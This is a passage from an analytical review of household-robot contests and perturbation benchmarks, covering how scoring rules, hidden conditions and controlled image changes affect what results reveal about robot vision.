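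Vision also seems to matter. For 14 chores, Larchenko and colleagues replaced their learned policy with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which controlled the robot through short programs. At first it estimated positions from the colour images and missed objects by centimetres. The team then had it read positions from the depth images, where the largest error was about a thousandth of a millimetre. On these chores Astra reached a *Q* of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy, which did not use depth. Astra had also practised each chore beforehand, and the simulation paused while it computed, so more accurate positions explain only part of the difference. The contest also makes vision easier than it is in a home, because no real depth camera is as accurate as the simulated one and a physical robot would have to cope with glass and sunlight.

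The clearest distribution shift was in the position of a tray of bacon. In seven of the ten public runs of 2026, the tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 cm below its height in all the training demonstrations. The learned policy's *Q* for cooking bacon dropped from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. The policy may have failed to recognise the tray there, or it may have seen the tray and still reached for the usual height. The lower shelf cannot fully explain the drop, because the policy also scored zero in the other three runs. IF1001 averaged about 0.45 on the same chore, so the chore was possible.

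A low score in this contest is therefore weak evidence of bad vision, but a completed chore shows that the robot saw well enough for that run. Giving the same robot the true object positions would help separate vision failures from other failures. The HomeRobot organisers did something similar with object outlines. A team could have made this comparison in 2025 by entering the same system on both the privileged track and the other track, but none appears to have done so, and the BEHAVIOR organisers dropped the privileged track in 2026.

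## Physical contests in furnished rooms

A robot in a real furnished flat or kitchen has to work without the exact depth images that the BEHAVIOR simulator provides, and the organisers can change the room, the objects or the task shortly before a run. RoboCup@Home has held contests of this kind since 2006. The European research network euROBIN held one in three kitchens in 2024, and the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing added a household event in 2026.

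| Contest | What teams knew beforehand | What came late | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup@Home | The kinds of task and some of the objects | The flat and most of the objects, two days ahead | Robots work on their own |
| euROBIN | The three kitchens and most of the objects | The command, and in harder tasks the kitchen | Lowers the score for that step |
| Beijing household event | The chores | The moment at which a parcel arrives | Halves the score for the whole run |

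### Changing tests at RoboCup@Home

Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2019) explain in *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* that in the league's first two years a robot either passed or failed each test, which made its performance hard to analyse. From 2008 it earned points for each goal it reached within a test, and the organisers raised the difficulty every third year. The best teams' share of the available points kept falling. In 2014 the league therefore began to measure single abilities and repeat tests, so that luck would matter less. Scores rose in 2016, then dropped in 2017 to one of the lowest levels in the league's history. By then the organisers had made the tasks harder and split the league into three divisions, and many experienced teams had changed division. A falling score in this contest is therefore poor evidence that robot vision got worse.

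The objects used in that period were easy by the standards of a home. In 2018 a robot had to recognise about 25 objects, which stood well apart, no more than 5 cm from the edge of a surface, and were at most partly hidden. Robots reliably detected people who were standing, but they did less well with people sitting and badly with people lying down, although a person on the floor may be the one who most needs help. Matamoros and colleagues also note that every program they knew of analysed the video frame by frame and then discarded the results. If a box then blocked the view of a mug, the robot had no record that the mug was there.

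Teams could leave out parts of a test. In the division without hardware restrictions, every team skipped opening the cupboard door in 2017, and most skipped it again in 2018. A robot that leaves the cupboard shut is not tested on identifying what is inside, so here too other weaknesses hide some vision failures. Matamoros and colleagues found that teams also leave many successful methods out of the papers they publish about their robots.

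By 2025 a robot could face up to 50 objects. In Robohub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* (2026), Raphael Memmesheimer, who leads the team NimbRo and has won the contest five times, describes how teams prepare. They have two days to assemble their robots and train them on an unfamiliar flat and everything in it. The organisers usually buy groceries in a local shopping centre, so teams can expect drinks and snacks but cannot know the brands in advance. Some objects come from YCB, a public collection of household items, and teams can photograph those at home.

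NimbRo spends much of its effort on labelling pictures quickly. It trained a model on objects from past contests to mark anything in a picture that might be an object. The software then compares these candidates with reference pictures of the new objects and labels about 60% of the training data automatically. The team used this method in Brazil in 2025. In Korea in 2026, the team also generated training pictures from video.

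Detectors that accept object names as text, which many HomeRobot teams used in 2023, would make this work unnecessary if they were good enough. Memmesheimer says these detectors do well with five to ten kinds of object but could not distinguish all 50, and had trouble within categories such as drinks. In such cases the robot finds a drink but brings the wrong one, rather than overlooking the object. This mistake may matter much more to someone who asked for a particular bottle than to someone tidying up.

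RoboCup@Home tests how fast a team can adapt its robot, as Amazon's contest did in 2017 by revealing objects late. Nobody will spend two days labelling pictures in an ordinary home, so a good result is weaker evidence of how well a robot would work in its first hour there.

### Familiar and unfamiliar kitchens

*Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) reports on the euROBIN contest, held in Nancy in November 2024. Seven teams entered the league for household robots. Each team first chose the kitchen in which it felt most confident, out of three, as its base. In the first task, the robot picked up an object and delivered it within that kitchen. In the second, it picked up the object in its base kitchen and delivered it in a kitchen that the referees drew at random. In the third, the referees drew the kitchens for both pickup and delivery.

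A program generated the command just before the run, such as taking the Pringles from a cabinet in one kitchen and giving them to a person in another. This kept teams from writing a fixed script. Most objects came from two public collections, but teams could choose to handle unknown objects that the organisers brought. Each team had up to three ten-minute attempts per task, and the best one counted.

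The design comes close to a controlled experiment, because the same robot does similar work in a room its team knows well and in others. Serra and colleagues report that robots generally found their way and understood spoken commands. Success rates dropped when an object was partly hidden, unknown or surrounded by clutter. Even in their base kitchens, robots struggled with cabinets, drawers and dishwashers, mostly because the arm movements were hard to plan. These problems were worse in the randomly assigned kitchens. Serra and colleagues give no percentages for these results, so the size of the drop is unknown.

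Several features of the contest make the drop hard to interpret. The later tasks required longer journeys as well as new rooms. Teams could also accept a lower score to replace part of a command with an object, action or place they preferred, so the teams that faced the difficult conditions were mainly those that had chosen to. None of the kitchens was wholly unfamiliar, because teams had exchanged maps and 3D models of the furniture in the months before the event. If robots had more trouble in these kitchens even with the models, they would probably do worse still in a kitchen that nobody had measured.

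Sharing was the main purpose of the contest. Teams offered one another 90 modules, which could be software, hardware or data, and earned extra points for using them. Software for detecting objects and estimating their pose was among the most widely reused. Reuse is sensible engineering, but teams that use the same detector are also subject to its failures. If five of them overlook the same cup, they may have exposed only one weakness in one program.

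The referees' concern about preparation was with a separate league for industrial robots. Each robot had to find an electronic task board on a table and carry out a fixed series of operations on it, such as probing a circuit and wrapping a cable. The referees placed the board at random, but the teams had had access to it beforehand. Although most completed steps earned high marks for style, the referees noted that early access may have encouraged solutions tailored to this board, which might not work in more varied conditions. Random placement tests whether a robot can locate the board, but only a different board would show whether the robot can recognise a button or socket it has not practised on. The same doubt applies to the kitchens, although Serra and colleagues raise it only for the board.

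### A parcel at the door in Beijing

The household event in Beijing opened on 18 August 2026 in a smart apartment, with 38 teams. Under the rules reported by Global Times (2026), tidying the living room was worth 75 points, folding clothes in the bedroom 100, and washing and hanging up laundry 125. Robots lost points for collisions, for dropping things and for crossing boundaries. At some point a voice announced that a parcel had arrived, and the robot had to stop its task, bring the parcel in, and then resume.

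The parcel was less of a surprise than the secret task at the 2015 DARPA finals. Photographs in the Chinese news agency 中新网's report *北京：机器人集中“竞聘”家庭保姆* (2026) show a robot fetching the parcel on the first of three days, so at least the later teams knew to expect it and were uncertain only about when. The interruption mainly tests whether a robot keeps track of its progress through a task, which was also difficult in the BEHAVIOR Challenge.

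The Chinese company Galbot won with 305 points. Its robot worked without human help and finished fastest, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026), which reads like company publicity. The article calls 305 nearly full marks, which does not fit a maximum of 300 unless the parcel or an early finish earned extra points. It also says 16 teams competed. 杨 (2026), in *硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步*, a Beijing Daily report, gives the same number for the Games' catering event, which Galbot also won. The 北青网 figure may belong to that event, or 16 teams may have reached a household final.

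Second place went to Harbin Engineering University and its partner Swancor, a materials company. Their robot did all the chores by itself after more than three months of preparation, according to the university's account, as reported by 赵 (2026) in *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩*. So two robots apparently completed a long series of chores, including folding and laundry, in a real flat. But both accounts come from the teams that did well, and nobody appears to have published a full table of scores or a list of the other 36 robots' mistakes.

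Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told 杨 that autonomous robots had done better in the preliminary rounds than many people expected, but that a slight change in an object's material, softness or angle could still lead them to a wrong decision. 孙 and 华 (2026), in *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, quote Galbot's founder, Wang He, who concedes that collecting data for unfamiliar scenes is still a bottleneck, as is the cost. His admission carries some weight because it runs against his company's interest.

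The clearest account of failures at the Games is of a firefighting event held at a fire station. Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026) reports that three of the 12 teams that competed on the day finished. Robots had to identify hazardous substances, close valves and put out a fire within 30 minutes. Rain and changing light made it harder for them to recognise things, and a member of one team said that conditions often differed from those they had simulated in the laboratory. Robots in a flat would not have to deal with rain, but the daylight from the windows would still change during the day.

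Fung (2026), a robotics lecturer in Cardiff, wrote after the Games in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from sorting clothes for different programmes to ironing. This is consistent with the result from Beijing, because the event covered only part of that process and winning it required one good run. Rodney Brooks, a retired MIT roboticist quoted in Scientific American, said after a robot half-marathon in April that when people see a robot do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

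### The price of human help

In Beijing, a single human intervention meant the whole run was scored as remote-controlled, which halved its points, so it could earn at most 150 of the 300 available. An autonomous robot that tidied the living room and folded the clothes perfectly earned 175, more than any remote-controlled robot could, even without attempting the laundry task. Gong told 孙 and 华 that the rule was meant to wean robots off human intervention.

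Under this rule, a team can lose points by helping a robot that gets stuck. Suppose an operator could complete all the remaining tasks. Taking over would raise the score to 150 if the robot had earned 60 points by itself, but would lower it to 150 if the robot had earned 200, so in the second case the team should leave the robot stuck. Taking over raises the score only if the robot has earned fewer points than the operator could still add.

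Autonomy is the better choice if a team expects its robot to score more than half as much autonomously as it would under remote control. 北青网 reports that most teams in the Games' practical events chose remote control. Unless they were merely being cautious, these teams expected their robots to score less than half as much autonomously as under remote control. However, a student competitor told 杨 that more teams had entered autonomously than in 2025.

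A score of 120 could therefore mean 120 points earned autonomously or 240 earned with an operator. These are quite different results for robot perception, because the operator may have done the recognising, as at the DARPA finals. Judging robot vision from such a ranking requires knowing the mode of every run.

The euROBIN organisers priced human help for each step of a task. In simplified form, a completed step scored

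$$k \cdot l \cdot \left( b\left(1 + \frac{q}{50}\right) - p \right)$$

where *b* is the number of points for the step, *q* a mark from 0 to 10 that referees gave for the quality of the performance, and *p* the deduction for faults such as collisions. The factor *l* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for a remote-controlled robot. The factor *k* is 10 if the robot used a module from another team and 1 if it did not. A borrowing team passed a quarter of its points for the step to the team that had made the module.

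Scoring each step separately preserves more information than the Beijing rule, because a robot that needs help with the dishwasher keeps full marks for finding the plate. But the tenfold bonus outweighs almost everything else. If a step is worth 100 points and remote control halves the score, a remote-controlled robot with a borrowed module earns 500 points and keeps 375, while an autonomous robot that relies on its own team's work earns 100. Serra and colleagues write that the scoring may sometimes have favoured remote control. They do not attribute this to the bonus, though it could easily have had this effect. They recommend scoring autonomous and remote-controlled robots separately, which would also make failures easier to find. Robots rarely handled objects fully autonomously in Nancy, and several teams relied on operators or other human help.

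### Holson's tasks and a company's own trials

A household challenge does not need an arena. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 tasks for humanoid robots and demonstrated the tasks himself. They fall into five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The gold tasks include using a key, going through a door that closes by itself, and cleaning a greasy pan. Holson expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones.

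Three months later, Physical Intelligence, which had developed the π0.5 model that the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners adapted, published its own attempt in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company claims gold in three categories and silver in the other two. It further trained a newer model on demonstrations of each task, usually less than nine hours' worth. On average, the robots completed a task in 52% of runs and made 72% progress. For comparison, the company trained a standard vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier training on robot data. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress.

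Holson tells Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he chose tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought they required a sense of touch. The attempt showed, to his surprise, that robots can use vision to judge force. The company's robots have no force sensors, but a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows the rubber on the fingertips and the object in the grip changing shape, as when the knife bends and the bread gives way. The model can infer from this how hard the robot is pressing.

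The method fails if something covers the camera. In one silver task, the robot has to pull a thin plastic bag over its gripper to pick up dog mess. Harvey (2025) points out in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that the bag blinds the wrist cameras just when the robot needs them most. A robot that relies on its cameras for touch as well as sight then loses both. The company reports that it mastered this task too, but gives no success rate.

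Physical Intelligence discloses where it departed from Holson's rules. It used a robot without wheels for some tasks, and its robot picked up the key from a table, whereas a person handed it over in Holson's version. The robot could not do the gold laundry task because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve. It also needed a metal tool to peel an orange, so the company did not count that task as a success. Scientific American reports 11 completed tasks, while the company's page describes ten successes, or 11 with the orange.

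### What a referee and an appointed hour add

A company that runs its own trials decides what counts as a success, which attempts to include and when the robot is ready. Physical Intelligence may have decided all of this fairly, and its 52% average is far more informative than a single video. But the company does not state the number of runs or the success rate for each task. The robots could have succeeded about half the time on every task, or nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others. A referee would have applied the same rulings on the key and the metal tool to every entrant, and recorded each failed attempt.

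The appointed hour prevents a team from waiting for a good moment. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time will produce at least one good video in five takes with a probability of

$$1 - 0.48^5 \approx 0.97$$

In a contest with a single run, the same robot fails almost half the time. Contests often allow more attempts. If the best of three counts, as in Nancy, the robot would succeed 89% of the time. In Beijing, according to 北青网, teams had to repeat their skills afterwards to rule out cheating and had up to five attempts. Galbot's robot needed only one. Such a check can expose a hidden operator, but a robot that works 30% of the time would still pass it five times out of six.

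A contest's fixed schedule also exposes a robot to failures unrelated to vision, such as the program crash that made the UBC team lose its scored run in 2009. Few contests include enough runs to measure a success rate precisely, while a company can repeat a task a hundred times in an afternoon or a week. But the company usually repeats the task under the conditions it trained the robot for. Holson warns that the robots he admired might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to require about ten times as much data. A company could test this without entering a contest by letting an outsider choose the sock, the table and the time of day, and by announcing the number of runs before the first one.

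## Tests that degrade or alter the robot's view on purpose

Researchers can use a controlled perturbation to check Holson's worry about a different table or different lighting. They run a robot on a task, change one thing it sees, and run the task again. Everything else stays the same, so any fall in the success rate measures the effect of that change. The fall in accuracy on ObjectNet, by contrast, combined the effects of rotation, room and camera angle. Automated failure searches are designed instead to find the most damaging change.

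There are two common ways to express the result, where *S* is the success rate:

$$\text{fall} = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{changed}}, \qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{S_{\text{changed}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

A robot that never succeeds loses nothing, so a small fall means little without the score it started from.

### The RoboSense Challenge of 2025

The RoboSense Challenge brought changed viewing conditions into a public contest, held with the robotics conference IROS in 2025. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The RoboSense Challenge*, report that 143 teams from 16 countries registered. The contest had five tracks, each with its own data, score and hidden test set:

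| Track | What changes | What the score measures | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with language | Camera images, through blur, bad weather or sensor faults | Answers to questions about traffic | 43.5 | 61.0 |
| Social navigation | Indoor surroundings, with people walking about | Reaching a goal directly while keeping away from people | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Sensor placement | The position of laser scanners on a car | Object detection (mAP) | 60.5 | 78.4 |
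| Drone navigation | The viewpoint, with aerial pictures of unfamiliar places | Finding the picture that fits a description | 37.3 | 49.8 |
| Cross-platform detection | The machine that carries the scanner | Object detection (mAP) | unclear | 58.5 |

Only the social navigation track takes place indoors. The driving-with-language and sensor-placement tracks concern cars, and the drone track concerns aerial pictures. In the cross-platform detection track, software trained on data from a car's laser scanner has to find cars and pedestrians from a drone or a four-legged robot. The four outdoor tracks show how strongly a system can depend on the view it learned from, but they are only indirectly relevant to a robot that looks for a cup with a camera at arm's length.

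The baseline's score on the cross-platform track is unclear because the published figures conflict. The leaderboard lists 45.07%, which is also the baseline's score for cars seen from a drone. The winner's 58.54%, however, is the average of its scores for cars and pedestrians seen from the four-legged robot. The same average for the baseline is 47.07% or 35.01%, depending on which of two published scores for cars is right.

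In social navigation, a simulated robot had to get within 20 cm of a goal in a home, office, shop or public building, with up to six people moving around. Success made up 40% of the score, the directness of the route 30%, and the share of time spent at least half a metre from everyone another 30%. The winning team, Are Ivan, succeeded in 66.0% of runs, compared with 54.0% for the baseline. Its robot hit a person in 32.4% of runs, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. If a run with a collision cannot count as a success, nearly all of the winner's failures were collisions. The winner's score for keeping its distance from people was 86.3%, the same as the baseline's.

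All five winning teams started from the baseline program, Falcon, and finished within a point of one another. One team, Are Ivan, had its robot learn repeatedly from its most successful practice runs. Another, DUO, covered random parts of the depth images with black rectangles during training to prepare the robot for people blocking its view. This team raised success to 65.2%, but teams that didn't mask images gained just as much, so further training may account for part of the improvement. The contest had no matching runs in empty buildings, so it didn't measure how much the people lowered success.

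### Better scores and smaller falls

The contest's leaderboards rank systems by their scores under changed conditions and usually omit their scores under familiar conditions. A team can therefore win by building a better system overall, even if its score drops as much as its rivals' scores do when conditions change.

Point Loom, the team that came second in sensor placement, published the missing comparison, based on its own measurements. The baseline scored 87.9% with the scanners in fixed positions and 63.0% with varying positions. Point Loom's system scored 90.4% and 74.6%. It was only slightly better with fixed positions, but its score fell by 15.8 points when the positions varied, compared with 24.9 for the baseline.

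Another team in that track, Smartqiu, raised the baseline score from 60.5% to 72.9% by merging several consecutive scans, and then to 74.3% by training on data from several scanner positions. Most of the gain came from denser scans, which probably help a detector wherever its scanner sits. Detectors tend to learn where objects usually are relative to the scanner, and those coordinates change when the scanner moves. The winning team, LRP, addressed this more directly by describing each small group of points by its local shape, and used an ordinary detector only for objects more than 30 metres away. LRP improved on the baseline by 18 percentage points, or about 30%, though Kong and colleagues report this as 18% relative to the baseline.

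Teams in the cross-platform track dealt with a new viewpoint in two ways. The winner estimated where the ground was in each new scan and rotated the scene until it was level, so that the viewpoint was familiar again. This added 5.09 points. The team DUTLu_group varied its training data by tilting the car's scans at random to imitate a walking or flying machine, which raised its score for cars by 14.5 points.

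In the drone track, the winner trained separate small networks for satellite, drone and ground pictures, and deleted words such as "north" from the descriptions. Its system still ranked the right picture first for only 38% of descriptions. The winner of the driving track trained on answers generated by a larger model, joined the six camera views in a fixed order, and combined several models' answers by voting. The second and third teams used a version of the baseline model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so some of their advantage may come from model size rather than any defence against bad images.

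### Still pictures of difficult scenes

Three studies from 2026 make controlled changes to the kinds of scene a household or tabletop robot encounters. They are benchmarks rather than contests, because the researchers chose the models and ran the tests themselves, without competing teams or a deadline.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. No robot moves in this test. A model receives a still image and has to choose an answer, or mark an object or a place to put one. The 7,183 examples cover four kinds of difficulty:

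- Material includes glass, mirror-like surfaces, busy patterns and objects that blend into the background.
- Viewpoint includes odd camera angles and objects that are tiny or cut off by the edge of the picture.
- Lighting includes scenes that are wholly or partly too bright or too dark.
- Geometry includes objects that are hidden, bent, stacked or crowded together.

Only 2,596 of the examples are controlled changes. Wu and colleagues made these by editing ordinary pictures with image-generating software, and people checked the results. On the edited pairs, the Qwen3.6 family fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, and the older Qwen3.5 family from 53.5% to 36.8%. The InternVL3.5 family fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%, but its low score left little room to fall.

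The other examples were difficult from the start and have no easier version for comparison, so scores on the full set do not measure a drop in performance. The best model scored 58.1% overall, and no model exceeded 28.3% on stacked objects. On tasks that required drawing a box around an object, the main results counted a box only if it overlapped the true one by 95%, although a robot can often pick up a bowl without knowing its outline that exactly. GPT-5.5 scored 15.0% on these tasks under that rule and 80.3% when the required overlap was 50%.

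Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the pictures before a small Qwen model answered. Their program identified the main difficulty, such as darkness, and had an image editor correct it. This raised the model's accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. The same editor had helped create the difficult pictures, so it may be better at undoing its own changes than at removing a real shadow.

### A high score that does not last

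*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that control a robot arm. The tasks come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects according to an instruction, and are not industrial despite the paper's title. Four of the models are VLA models. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop, as IF1001's entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge did.

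Wang and colleagues ran every model on the ordinary tasks and then on versions with one kind of change each. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Camera position | Robot | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout | Average of the six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 84.4 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
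| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 75.9 | 73.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 80.5 |

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on the ordinary tasks, at 98.10%, but fell to 73.91% under the changes. π0.5 scored lowest, at 96.52%, but fell only to 85.31%, so a buyer who relied on the ordinary scores would have chosen the less robust model.

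Wang and colleagues list the Xiaomi result as awaiting verification and exclude it from strict comparisons. They consider only the results for π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM to follow the official procedure fully. But GR00T-N1.7 shows the same pattern, scoring 97.88% on the ordinary tasks and 75.12% under the changes. All six models score within 1.6 points of each other on the ordinary tasks, so their ranking there means little.

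The average also depends on which changes the researchers chose to include. It gives a change to the robot's appearance or build the same weight as a change of lighting, although a household with one robot may never change its arm. Without the robot column, π0.5 averages 87.3% and GR00T-N1.7 averages 82.5%, which halves the gap. The columns that match the intended home are more useful to a buyer than the average.

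Changing the lighting hardly affected the scores of any of the six models, but moving the camera lowered each score by at least 24 points. This is probably because the models learn to judge how far to reach by where an object appears in the image, which changes when the camera moves but not when the light dims.

### Hiding and delaying the view during a task

A change of lighting or camera lasts for the whole run, but a real robot's view can also fail partway through, for example when the arm covers the object or a camera's images arrive late. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), another benchmark built on the LIBERO tasks, tests such failures by altering the images while the robot acts. It covers about 196,000 simulated runs with three VLA models and three world-action models.

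| What the experimenters did | Success of π0.5 | Lowest and highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.2% | 92.5% to 98.8% |
| Masked some or all of the target object | 93.4% | 81.0% to 93.4% |
| Masked the gripper or the point of contact | 47.5% | 16.2% to 71.6% |
| Removed one of the two camera views | 22.7% | 10.1% to 29.3% |
| Delayed, froze or replayed one view | 20.5% | 16.6% to 34.5% |

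Hiding the object that the robot is supposed to pick up makes surprisingly little difference. In these runs the object is in a familiar place, so a model can reach for that place without seeing the object. The result is therefore not good evidence that the models work out where the object is from other clues in the scene.

To separate these explanations, the experimenters put a different object where the target usually was. Success fell to 22.25% for π0.5 and to 4.75% for FastWAM, and the gripper often touched only the wrong object. When an extra object shared only the target's colour, π0.5's success rate was 93.00%. The models could therefore usually tell the objects apart, but they relied heavily on where the target had been in training. This reliance could also explain why the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners' policy failed when the bacon was on a lower shelf.

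Other failures in *LIBERO-VPro* may have little to do with vision. π0.5 succeeded in 64.8% of runs when a container started closed instead of open, and in 30.3% when an object started in a different pose. When the experimenters left the scene unchanged and only made the images ambiguous about these two properties, it succeeded in 97.1% and 83.7% of runs, respectively. A model may detect that a drawer is closed and still not open it, because the demonstrations never required that step.

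The experimenters also ran π0.5 and a world-action model, LaWAM, on a real arm, with ten runs for each combination of task, model and condition. In a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded every time with normal images, never when the main camera's picture was black, and once when a different object was in the target's usual place. Ten runs are too few to give an exact rate, but chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from ten successes to none or one. Delaying the main camera's picture reduced π0.5 to two successes on this task but had no effect on a shorter task.

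These models were trained with two working cameras, so some of the drop in performance with a black picture may come from unfamiliar input, as with the learned baseline in the HomeRobot contest.

### A service that reports little effect

By contrast, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *RoboChallenge* that background changes and occlusion do not hamper current VLA models. Their evidence comes from a public service, also called RoboChallenge, that tests submitted models on ten real robots.

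A team downloads demonstrations of each task, trains a model and runs it on its own computer. That computer receives the robot's camera images over the internet and sends back movement commands. The service publishes a ranking, so it works like a contest without a closing date. Its operators cannot check which model a team is running, or even whether a person is steering the arm. The first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 jobs on or around a table, such as stacking bowls and watering a plant, with ten runs each. The best initial entry, a π0.5 model trained separately for each task, completed about 43% of its runs.

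Yakefu and colleagues found that how people place the objects strongly affects the score. They have seen success change from 0% to 100% with the same objects, task and model. When a model's own developers prepared the scene, they noticed where a box had to lie for the robot to succeed and kept putting it there. The service therefore lays a reference picture over the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match, which makes results more repeatable. The reference pictures come from episodes left out of training, but these episodes belong to the same set of demonstrations as the training data, so the objects are in the kinds of places where the models learned to find them.

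The lighting still changes from day to day, and the cameras slowly shift. Yakefu and colleagues accept this as variation that a good model should tolerate. In a small demonstration of such tolerance, they took one input from a typical run, altered or covered parts of the images by hand, and gave the models both versions. The proposed movements stayed largely the same.

This is weak support for a claim about robots completing tasks. Yakefu and colleagues show the movements on a graph but do not say how large a difference would have mattered, and they do not count successful runs with and without the changes. In a real run, each movement also determines the next picture. Suppose a covered background causes a serious error in only 2% of a model's decisions, and a task takes 50 decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without any is

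$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A comparison at a single moment would probably miss an effect of this size, even though the effect could spoil most runs. But a robot that looks again can correct some of its errors, so the true success rate could be well above 36%.

Matching movements also don't show that a model can interpret the altered picture. A model that did not use the picture and always reached for the same spot would pass this test perfectly. Yakefu and colleagues could have checked for this by also moving the object in the picture, which should change the proposed movement.

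### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the conflict disappears when each factor is considered separately. Wang and colleagues' simulated tests support the claim about backgrounds. The four VLA models they tested still succeeded in 90% to 96% of runs with a changed background, and in 94% to 97% with changed lighting. FastWAM's success rate fell to 66.6% with a changed background, but it is a world-action model, and Yakefu and colleagues were writing about VLA models.

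Yakefu and colleagues' statement about occlusion is too broad. The runs in *LIBERO-VPro* support it when the mask covers the target object but contradict it when the mask covers the gripper. Tests that put a different object in the target's place suggest that the models cope with a hidden target partly because they do not need to look at it. One sign of this weakness is that the models perform worse when testers move a box. RoboChallenge's matched starting scenes would tend to hide the weakness because they keep objects in familiar places.

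Camera position is a more serious problem for RoboChallenge because the service does not control it. Moving the camera was one of the most damaging changes in the simulated tests. Mounted cameras that drift slowly probably move much less than that, but Yakefu and colleagues do not report how far their cameras drift or whether scores fall as they drift.

The large drops in *RoboStressBench* do not directly contradict the claim about VLA models, because naming or outlining an object in a dark picture is a different task from moving an arm towards it, and a model can fail at one and manage the other. But such errors could still affect a robot that uses a vision-language model to decide what to fetch, before its arm moves.

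None of these studies measures how often a real robot finishes a task with and without a changed background. The real-robot runs in *LIBERO-VPro* tested missing, late and contradictory views and a misplaced object, but not the background or the lighting. RoboChallenge has the robots to measure this. Its operators have proposed comparing models by having a tester set up the scene and then running a randomly chosen model without telling the tester which one it is. They could choose the tablecloth at random in the same way and count completed tasks. They would need about 60 runs with each cloth to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 70%, and the service now allows ten runs per task.

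## What the contests share, where they differ and what a result supports

Nearly all the contests from 2007 to 2026 hid part of the test from entrants and ranked the results. They differed in who made the scenes hard, whether the robot's decisions affected what it saw, and whether anyone could tell afterwards that vision had caused a failure.

| Test | Who or what made it hard | Hidden beforehand | Did a robot act? | What earned points | Can vision failures be singled out? |
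|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Robot Vision Challenge, 2007–09 | Organisers' choice of objects | The room and most of the objects | Yes | One well-placed box per object | Partly, thanks to a software-only league |
| Solutions in Perception, 2011 | Organisers' choice of objects and scenes | New recordings | No | Names and poses | Yes |
| Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 | Clutter in the bins | The contents of each bin | Yes | Products delivered | Rarely |
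| Attacks and defences, 2017 | Rival teams | Photographs and rivals' programs | No | Correct labels | Yes |
| ObjectNet, 2019 | Random rooms, angles and rotations | Nothing, but its licence forbids training on it | No | Correct labels | Yes |
| Robotic Vision Challenge, 2019 | Simulated homes, light and camera route | Correct answers | No | Labels, positions and stated uncertainty | Yes |
| Scene Understanding Challenge, from 2020 | Organisers' buildings and changes | True object maps | In the active modes | A map of objects | Partly, by comparing modes |
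| HomeRobot, 2023 | Unfamiliar homes and objects | Test homes | Yes | Object delivered | Partly, by supplying true outlines |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025–26 | Long chores and varied starting positions | The final runs | Yes, in simulation | Goal conditions met | Rarely |
| RoboCup@Home | Organisers' flat and shopping | Flat and most objects, until two days before | Yes | Goals reached | Rarely |
| euROBIN, 2024 | A random draw and the teams' own choices | The command | Yes | Completed steps | Rarely |
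| Beijing household event, 2026 | Organisers' choice of chores | When the parcel would arrive | Yes | Completed chores | No published list of errors |

Tests in which software only interprets pictures give the clearest evidence about vision, but they reveal little about how a robot would act on the software's answers. When a cup is missing from the results of a test in which the robot moves, the robot may not have seen it, may not have been able to reach it or may have dropped it.

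### From a failure to its frequency

One failed run proves that a system can fail in that way. To estimate how often it will fail, someone has to decide which situations to include. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as its average over environments drawn at random from the conditions of interest, including the lighting, the table's texture and the positions of objects. Contest organisers usually choose hard scenes instead, because a test that every team passes cannot rank the teams.

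The failure rate in a home is a weighted average:

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

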